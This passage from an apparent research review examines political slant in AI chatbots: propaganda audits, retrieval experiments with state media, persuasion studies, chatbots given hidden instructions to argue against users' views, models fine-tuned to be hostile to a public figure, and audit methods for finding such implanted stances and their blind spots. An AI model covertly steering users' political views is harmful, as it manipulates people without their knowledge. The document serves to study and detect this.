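Greene and Shapiro offer the fairest estimate of how often a chatbot's users encounter Kremlin arguments, because a program sampled the questions and many of them resemble ordinary searches. GDI's figures are narrower and cover what happens once a user has reached a data void, so the two sets of results are not interchangeable. Neither describes answers in every language. In a related audit on voting in the 2026 US election, Greene and Shapiro's team and its partners found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

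### Chatbots against ordinary search

A chatbot's failure rate also needs to be compared with that of the tools people would otherwise use. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) compares six chatbots with web access to four search engines. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard gave each of them 30 questions in English, one neutral and one leading for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

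The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI failed because its useful warning didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. Google complained that many of the "failed" answers gave helpful context, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

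To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR used a narrower definition of failure, in which nothing challenged the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. That rule favours the search engines, since a user may never click on the one link that challenges the story, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time, while Google's usually debunked it.

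This is the fairest test of whether chatbots make the problem worse, because it compared them with web search on the same questions in the same weeks. Google's objection about rare questions applies to both. The chatbots also cited state-linked sites about as often as ordinary search results did, so much of what the audits measure is an old weakness of web search. The newer issue is how the model uses the pages. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests that the sources contributed to the failures. But the claims with the most state coverage may also be the hardest to check.

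### Changing only the documents

To show that retrieved pages change a model's answers, a researcher has to swap the pages while keeping the model and the question fixed. Li and colleagues did this with the state media articles they had extracted from training corpora. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B on 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each model had to choose which country a territory belongs to. The researchers asked the questions in several languages, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for Crimea.

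The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media articles. The state media articles were either in English, aimed mostly at foreigners, or in other languages, aimed mostly at domestic readers. In one setup, the software searched only the outlets of the country whose language the question used. In another, it searched the outlets of all the claimants together.

Li and colleagues measured bias as a relative difference:

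Δ = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) / agreement in the other claimants' languages

"Agreement" is the share of answers that match Wikipedia on who controls the territory. If 80 per cent of answers in the controlling country's language match, and 40 per cent of answers in the rivals' languages do, Δ is 100 per cent. When the software retrieved only one country's English-language articles, Δ exceeded 100 per cent for Llama and Command-R. State media shifted the answers towards the publishing country's claims without any change to the models' weights.

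English articles had a stronger effect than those in a country's own language, which is odd. Governments may write more polemically for foreigners, or English text may influence models more. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but a test with the same articles machine-translated into each language would.

Retrieval from Wikipedia brought the answers closer to Wikipedia in seven of eight settings. Retrieval from state media moved them further from Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings, moved them closer in two, and made no clear difference in six. The experiment is good evidence that retrieved pages can change an answer, but a poor guide to how much they do so in everyday use. The search pool contained only state media, the models are several generations old, and the format forced them to name an owner, whereas a chatbot could have explained the dispute.

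### Remedies and their costs

GDI tested the most obvious remedy, blocking known propaganda sites, on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The list cut the number of answers in which those sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same story. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A blocklist also needs constant updating, involves the same kind of political choice as Tilde's filter, and removes official statements that an answer may legitimately quote.

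Chatbots could instead decline to answer when the evidence is thin, as they used to do more often. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that refusals on controversial news fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false answers rose from 18 to 35 per cent. If both figures are shares of all questions, false answers rose from 26 to 35 per cent of the questions the chatbots answered, so roughly half of the rise from 18 to 35 per cent came from answering more questions. But the remaining answers, presumably correct, also rose from 51 to 65 per cent of the total, and users would lose those additional answers if chatbots went back to refusing often.

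A warning is less restrictive than a refusal. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their existing warnings about data voids on to chatbots, although search engines apply these warnings inconsistently and little is known about how they work in chatbots. Developers could also label state-owned sources, which would help most with the Russian-language citations in Latvia, but the label has to appear next to the claim.

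Another option is to draw on outlets from several sides. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, searching all the claimants' media together made answers more consistent across languages and less biased towards any one claimant. However, those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, so balancing partisan sources does not replace using a reliable one.

Filling the voids with accurate reporting addresses the cause. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that chatbots give more inaccurate information when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But someone has to pay for that reporting, and a publisher that blocks AI companies' crawlers to protect its income leaves the void unfilled. Reporters also can't cover every invented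 village battle before someone asks a chatbot about it.

Companies have so far tended to fix individual answers. After NPR shared the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This protects people who type the same questions, but it means no one can use a published list of test questions to check whether the product has improved.

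## Whether a slanted model changes readers' views

Audits measure how often a model gives slanted answers, but those answers have political influence only if they change readers' minds. To test whether they do, some researchers instruct a model to persuade people. Others give a model an undisclosed lean and have people use it for another purpose, such as writing an essay. A few test a model as its developer released it. Users would encounter an implanted stance much as they encounter an undisclosed lean, because they come for information or help and don't expect an argument. The persuasion experiments are far larger, though, and give a rough idea of how much a single conversation can change people's views.

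### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing the prompt did so by up to 27 per cent. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate. Size mattered less, with ten times as much computing power adding about 1.6 percentage points, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

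In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Video advertisements typically have a smaller effect. Models arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

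The loss of accuracy probably comes from the number of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models compete with people, including elite competitive debaters, to change participants' views on British policy questions. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

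Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the impression that the persuader had lied. So false claims have no special persuasive power, but a model pushed to make more claims may make more false ones without losing much credibility.

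Most of the effect fades. When the same team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The two results concern different questions and can't be combined into a single rate of decline, but they suggest that much of the loss comes early. A model with an implanted stance could offset some of this loss by repeating the stance each time the user asks about the subject.

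### Chatbots with an undisclosed lean

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions produced the slant, which participants were not told about. They had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot, and averaged five.

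In one task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and rated their support before and after. More than 80 per cent began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion. Someone might come across an implanted stance in a similar way.

On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right as Democrats who used the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98; e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model raised those odds about fourfold in both parties. The liberal model had no detectable effect beyond the neutral model's on those topics, apparently because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left.

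In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among four areas. They submitted a first version to the model for comment, discussed it and then revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned against their party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
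| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures compare each group with its own first budget, so they include any changes people would have made after talking to a neutral model. Nearly half the participants asked the model what it thought, so the task was closer to taking advice than to looking something up.

The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, and a fact-checker would find little to correct in their answers. The conservative model's answers focused on the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's focused on a more equitable society.

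The experiment was small, with about 50 people in each combination of party and model, and it measured opinions only immediately afterwards. It still shows that a model's hidden slant can change people's opinions on subjects they know little about, even against their party's usual position.

### Writing assistants

A slant can also reach people through text they think of as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant (Waldron 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards its side.

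Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 offered phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view than those of people who wrote unaided. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

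About 30 per cent of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted toward the model's side. This result is harder to dismiss because people who disagreed with the suggestions may have been more likely to reject them, which would have left this group further from the model's side.

The other experiment recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not change. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, not whether the new opinions lasted.

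*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often judged the assistant's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the ideas it had suggested. They still felt fully in control because they could edit the text. A stance implanted in a model that drafts essays or emails might therefore influence people who would never ask a chatbot for its opinion.

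### Warnings and knowledge of AI

Results are mixed on whether telling people about a slant reduces its effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their views.

In the chatbot experiment, 54 per cent of participants who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them from its influence. This is weaker evidence than a study that randomly assigned warnings would provide, because people who notice a slant may differ from those who don't. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

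People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the only clear result was for Democrats on conservative topics. Two of the budget comparisons showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis, but the evidence is too weak to support that, because they relied on participants' own estimates of their knowledge and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI.

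A warning worked better when it suggested that the model favoured the reader's political opponents. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison gave some participants short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the other party. ChatGPT then corrected these participants' mistaken beliefs 28 per cent less than those of people who saw a neutral message. The warned participants also argued back more.

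The difference may come from the setting, since somebody in a debate can answer an opponent while somebody drafting an essay is busy writing. But the warning about ChatGPT also made people resist accurate corrections. A campaign could exploit this by calling a reliable model biased, so general warnings may do harm where a specific, well-founded warning would help.

### Models used as released

A model can also influence people when nobody has given it a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests of 1968. The texts, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia, GPT-4o in its default style, or GPT-4o with a liberal or conservative framing.

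On a five-point scale where higher means more liberal, readers' opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the default summaries. The researchers describe this as a move from a moderate stance to leaning somewhat liberal, which makes a difference of 0.10 points sound larger than it is. The deliberately liberal summaries produced about twice that shift. The conservative summaries moved opinion 0.11 points the other way, mainly among conservatives.

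The default summaries had no clear effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, probably because the shift seen in the whole sample was too small to detect in these smaller groups. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4o leaned left or Wikipedia's accounts leaned right.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a steered model could move voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The effect disappeared when the same models were not steered, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would matter. A model's ordinary lean may therefore have little effect on people's views in conversation, even if a one-sided account of an unfamiliar event can have a small one.

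### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants saw slanted content. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the slant has to come up naturally. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

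For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening in a conversation. The others used the normal version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. It includes the team's earlier pilot on social media, which used the same chatbot.

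| Situation | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|
| Everyone given the hidden instruction for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Estimate for those whom the arguments reached | 0.07 |
| Pilot, with people paid to discuss the slanted topic | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.49. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over the eight weeks.

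Rarity explains part of the difference. Four in ten people with the hidden instruction never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on the people reached, they divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received the intended argument:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This estimate assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never received the argument, and it is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Time may matter too. The shift was about 0.10 among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, though the researchers did not choose these people at random.

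Users rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose customers by slanting its chatbot. However, people with the slanted version did not trust it less or send clearly fewer messages during the experiment, so the evidence for lost customers comes from what people said they would do.

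The pilot is a closer match for an implanted stance than the main experiment. A model with a hostile stance towards Senator Vale would express it only when a user asked about her, and would then devote the whole answer to her. In the pilot, the chatbot likewise had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, but only when the subject came up. A comparison group got a balanced account. The effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 three weeks later, and to 0.03, too small to detect, about nine weeks after the instruction ended.

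The pilot paid people to raise the topic, and few users would raise it unprompted. If one user in 20 asked about Vale and those users' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, the average shift across all users would be less than 0.01. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The share of people who ask about elections is higher, because each person has many conversations, but most of their questions will not be about the targeted candidate.

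A small average effect can still matter in a close election, especially if the people who ask chatbots about politics are undecided. Velez and colleagues instead expect that these people will tend to be engaged and hard to move. That seems right for presidential candidates but less convincing for a local candidate or an obscure ballot measure, where even an engaged voter may know as little as Fisher's participants knew about covenant marriage.

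### What happens when people choose

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which participants got a slanted model. In ordinary life, people can pick an assistant that suits their politics, and a slant would then mostly reach those who already agree with it. It might strengthen their views, as the conservative summaries did among conservative readers, but it would convert few opponents. People can also ask a second model. If the two disagree, their effects might cancel out, or users might believe whichever answer they liked better. Participants in the eight-week experiment could switch between DeepSeek and Claude, but both models had the same hidden instruction, so the experiment can't show which of these happens.

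None of these experiments measured whether a stance trained into a model has a lasting effect on the opinions of people who choose to use it. The chatbots tested by Fisher and Velez were slanted by instructions rather than training, and the researchers in the eight-week study cancelled their planned later survey because the initial effect was so small. Min and colleagues showed that 100 examples can make a model hostile to a public figure, but they did not test whether its answers changed anyone's opinion. Phrases such as "so-called innovation" might put readers off instead.

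Researchers could offer voters several assistants, one of them fine-tuned against a little-known candidate. They would record how many people chose that assistant and asked it about the candidate, then survey everyone again a month later to see whether their views of the candidate had changed.

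## Auditing a model for unusual stances

Someone who gets one hostile answer about Senator Vale from a chatbot can't tell whether the model always replies this way or whether other models do the same. An audit tries to find out by asking many questions many times. Outside auditors usually see only the answers, not the training data or the weights. They may also not know that Vale is the target, so they have to look for subjects on which the model is slanted before they can measure the slant.

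### The four stages of RAVEN

Min and colleagues designed an audit for this situation, called RAVEN (Response Anomaly Vigilance). It searches for questions on which a model gives the same answer every time while most other models give a different one:

1. GPT-4o writes ten questions for each of 36 combinations of a topic and a perspective, such as vaccination and uncertain attitudes towards it. The 12 topics have 30 questions each, or 360 in total.
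2. Each model answers every question six times at a temperature of 0.7.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sorts each set of six answers into groups with the same meaning.
4. The software compares the model's most common answer with those of the other models and computes a suspicion score.

The researchers applied this method to GPT-4o and to untouched versions of the four open-weight models from their fine-tuning experiment. All 10,800 answers took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, so even a small organisation could run it.

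In the first stage, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write questions that would maximise detection, with wording that ranged "from neutral to charged language". They checked the questions for overtly leading phrases, but the set is still closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. The share of questions that raise a flag therefore doesn't show how often users would get flagged answers.

The third stage relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The judge puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "Vale wasted money on the bridge" entails "Vale wasted money", but not the reverse, so the two would go into different groups. The spread of answers over the groups gives the semantic entropy:

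SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the share of the six answers in group i. If all six mean the same, the entropy is 0. If all six differ, it is ln 6, or about 1.79. A model counts as suspiciously uniform on a question when its entropy is at most 0.3.

The suspicion score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds the comparison with other models:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is zero and falls as the entropy rises. Divergence combines the percentage of peer models that disagree with the average strength of their disagreement. The paper does not give the weights of these two parts, but equal weights fit all 12 published scores. For example, if three of the four peers disagree completely, divergence is (75 + 100) / 2 = 87.5 and the score is 40 + 52.5 = 92.5. If the same three disagree less sharply, the score can be as low as 85.

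The audit flags an answer if it is uniform and at least 60 per cent of peers disagree with it, which means at least three when there are four peers. The paper's main list includes only flags that score 85 or more.

### A question about vaccination

One question was whether any philosophical arguments support an uncertain stance on vaccination. Mistral-7B gave six answers, all meaning no. Because they form a single group, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 and confidence is 100.

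The other four models said yes or offered such an argument. GPT-4o mentioned scepticism and the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should be careful when the harms of an action are uncertain). DeepSeek's model cited the possibility of severe harm to an individual. Since all four contradicted Mistral, divergence is also 100, and the score is

S = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 100

Mistral was wrong here, because the question was whether such arguments exist, and a model can describe them while still recommending vaccines. But its peers were not all reliable, since Llama-3.1 made the doubtful claim that the philosophers John Rawls and Michael Sandel defended scepticism about vaccination. The score leaves out accuracy by design, so an invented reference counts towards the majority as much as a sound argument does.

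This was also the only flag among the 30 vaccination questions. A model that promoted vaccines should have been flagged on more of them, so the result looks more like one mistaken answer than like propaganda.

### The implanted models

Min and colleagues tested the audit on a known slant by running it on the four models they had used 100 biased examples to make hostile to a public figure. The five untouched models served as peers.

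| Implanted model | Relevant questions flagged | Average score of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 91.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 87.5 |

These detection rates are encouraging, though it's unclear how many questions they cover. The audit has 30 questions about this figure, but no whole number out of 30 gives 71.4 per cent, while five out of seven does. If the researchers used only seven questions for that model, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent. The average scores add little, because they include only questions that had already passed the cut-off of 85.

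The conditions also made detection easier. The researchers knew whom they had targeted and had included that person in the question set. None of the peer models had the implant. Only the questions on this topic told the models to end their answers with the label "positive", "negative" or "neutral".

The label matters because entailment compares claims, not attitudes. If one answer says that Vale's tax bill failed and another says that she neglected her district, both are hostile but neither entails the other. A strict judge would put them in different groups, so the entropy would rise and the model would pass the audit. A closing label of "negative" gives the judge a claim that all the hostile answers share. Auditing the same models without the label would show whether RAVEN can find hostility expressed in different ways.

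The audit also flagged untouched Llama-3.1 on one question about this figure, so a single flag isn't enough to tell an implanted model from an untouched one. The number of flags on a subject might be enough, but the paper gives percentages for the implanted models, not counts.

### Fourteen flags in 1,800

In the main audit, five untouched models answered 360 questions each, giving 1,800 model-question pairs. At the default entropy threshold, the audit flagged 14 of these pairs, or 0.8 per cent. Climate change had three flags, while Tesla, immigration policy and government surveillance had two each. Vaccination, feminism, atheism, social media and the public figure had one each. Amazon, McDonald's and artificial intelligence had none.

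Min and colleagues emphasise that the flags appeared in nine of the 12 topics. That sounds like a widespread problem, but 14 flags scattered at random over 12 topics would reach about as many:

12 × (1 − (11/12)¹⁴) ≈ 8.5

Chance alone would produce this topic count, so it is not evidence that some subjects are more prone to slant than others. The researchers report clear anomalies on ideological topics and only occasional ones on companies, but Tesla had two flags, more than vaccination, feminism or atheism.

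They also describe the flagged patterns as persisting through paraphrase. But each score is based on six answers to the same wording. A stance that survived rewording should raise flags on several related questions, and in five of the nine topics, only one of 150 pairs did so.

GPT-4o on climate change is the best candidate for a real stance. All three of its flags on the topic concerned moderate or balanced positions. When asked about a cautious middle-ground policy, it replied that such a policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models acknowledged trade-offs. Because the three flags came from closely related questions, they warrant further investigation. When a model has only one flag on a topic, as Llama-2 does on atheism, it makes sense to reword the question and ask again.

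### What the threshold tests show

Min and colleagues varied the settings and concluded that their strongest findings were robust. For the entropy threshold, they tried six values and found 14 flags at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With six answers, however, entropy can take only a few values:

| Split of the six answers | Entropy | Lowest tested threshold that allows it | Total flags at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
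| 6–0 | 0 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 5–1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 4–2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 3–3 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 25 |

One dissenting answer already gives an entropy of 0.45. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 therefore all demand unanimity, and their identical counts come from applying one rule three times. Where the rule does change, so does the count. Allowing a single dissenter adds three flags, and at 0.8, where even a three-three split passes, the total is 25. (The paper's appendix also describes an answer set with an entropy of 0.1, which no split of six answers can produce.)

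The tests of the reporting cut-off have a similar problem. Cut-offs of 25, 40, 55 and 70 all left the same 17 flags because no flag scored below 70. A cut-off of 85 left 12, and a cut-off of 100 left three.

Requiring unanimous answers can miss a strong slant, and a model can meet the requirement without having one. A model that was hostile to Vale in 90 per cent of its draws would give six hostile answers out of six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), so the requirement would often miss it. Finished assistants also often repeat themselves on subjects where nobody suspects a slant, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Every flag on the main list has an entropy of zero, so each receives the same 40 points for confidence, and only disagreement with peers determines their order.

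Drawing more answers per question would leave room for some disagreement under the entropy threshold of 0.3. With 12 answers, for example, one can differ from the rest, because the entropy is then 0.29. Min and colleagues report that drawing ten answers per question left their strongest flags unchanged, but ten answers must still be unanimous to stay under the threshold.

The choice of judge affected which cases were flagged. In a comparison that started from 17 flags, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced all of them, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 15 and Llama-3.2-3B reproduced 14. Both smaller judges missed the vaccination case. The researchers call such cases borderline and explain that small models tend to label opposing answers "neutral" instead of "contradiction". Here, "no, there are none" plainly contradicts "yes, some", so the smaller judges were wrong. This case had the highest possible score, so a high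 score does not guarantee that another judge would raise the same flag.

The researchers also read all the high-scoring cases and found that the groups made sense. This makes large sorting errors unlikely, but the check would have been stronger if the readers had not known which model the software had singled out.

### When the peers are the problem

RAVEN treats a view that most models share as normal. If two of Mistral's four peers had learned the same slant as Mistral, at most half of the peers could disagree with it, and Mistral would pass. This could easily happen, because developers train on much of the same web text and some train on other models' output. The nine current models that Waight and colleagues tested all favoured China's leaders more in Chinese than in English, so an audit in Chinese that used them as peers might find no outlier.

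A model that disagrees with all the others may also be right. If four models repeat a common misconception and the fifth consistently corrects it, RAVEN flags the fifth. RAVEN sensibly leaves human reviewers to decide whether the flagged model is right, but they need a standard other than agreement with the majority.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study that compared six models' texts on 107 political issues with the positions that the Swedish parties took in the election campaign. Grok stood apart from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. Because the parties provided a fixed scale, the study could also place the other five near the middle of Swedish politics. Comparing the models only with each other would have shown only that Grok was different. The scale is specific to Sweden,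 and the middle of Swedish politics would be well to the left in some other countries.

Of the five models in RAVEN's main audit, Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the rest from 2024 or early 2025, so the flags are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The method would work on newer models, and comparing current models with one another would be a better test of it.

### Testing a list of names

A model can also serve as its own standard. In their 2021 work on slanted summaries, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test that needs no peers, only a list of names that somebody might want to promote or attack. The tester inserts a name into each article of a test set and has the model summarise the article with and without it. Embeddings of the two summaries show how far apart they are in meaning, and averaging over the articles gives a distance x for each name. The tester then looks for outliers:

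index = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

M is the median distance over all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between a name's distance and M. A few extreme names hardly affect either figure, so a slanted name's large distance cannot mask it by inflating them. An index above 2.24 marks the name as suspicious. If M is 0.10, the MAD is 0.02 and Vale's distance is 0.30, her index is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1.4826 × 0.02), or about 6.7.

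The test was run on three models trained to slant summaries that mention Twitter, with the names of 40 large companies as candidates. It correctly identified Twitter. Facebook also had a high index, probably because the models represent the two companies similarly, so a name with a high index may be similar to the real target rather than the target itself.

The test compares the model only with itself, so it can find a slant that every other model shares. The tester also does not need to know whether the slant is praise, hostility or something else. An attacker could train the model to keep its summaries the same with and without the name, but in the researchers' experiments this also weakened the slant.

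The method's main weakness is that it needs a list of names. The test set has to run once for every name, which limits the length of the list, and the method will miss a local candidate whom nobody thought to include. A name can also exceed the threshold by chance. If the distances in an untouched model followed a normal distribution, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of 40 names had an index above 2.24. A notorious name could also exceed the threshold for good reason.

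An auditor could apply the idea to a chatbot by asking the same question about many senators. Distance in meaning would no longer work, because answers about different people should differ in their facts. The auditor would have to rate each answer's stance and look for outliers.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

The large developers have concentrated on a different problem, namely whether a model treats the left and the right alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 on five faults:

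- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification.

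Charged liberal questions worsened the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could reflect a political bias in the models, but the questions differ in more than their politics. On the border, the liberal question is why the country is funding racist militarisation while children die, and the conservative one is why it does not use the military. Such differences may bring out different faults even in a model that favours neither side.

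OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all answers showed signs of bias. Most answers in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 2 per cent of the political ones, which is still low. The test does not cover web search.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 American topics and nine kinds of task. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* documents the method. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses among three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader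 gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

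Using a Claude model to grade other Claude models is an obvious concern, so the company checked a sample of pairs with GPT-5 as the grader. Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the 92 per cent figure, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 82 per cent of the time. The general ranking of models is believable, but differences of one or two points are too small to trust.

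Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mentions that three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how the models handle political speech. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Much of the improvement was on requests for humorous stories and for persuasion.

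### What an average score can hide

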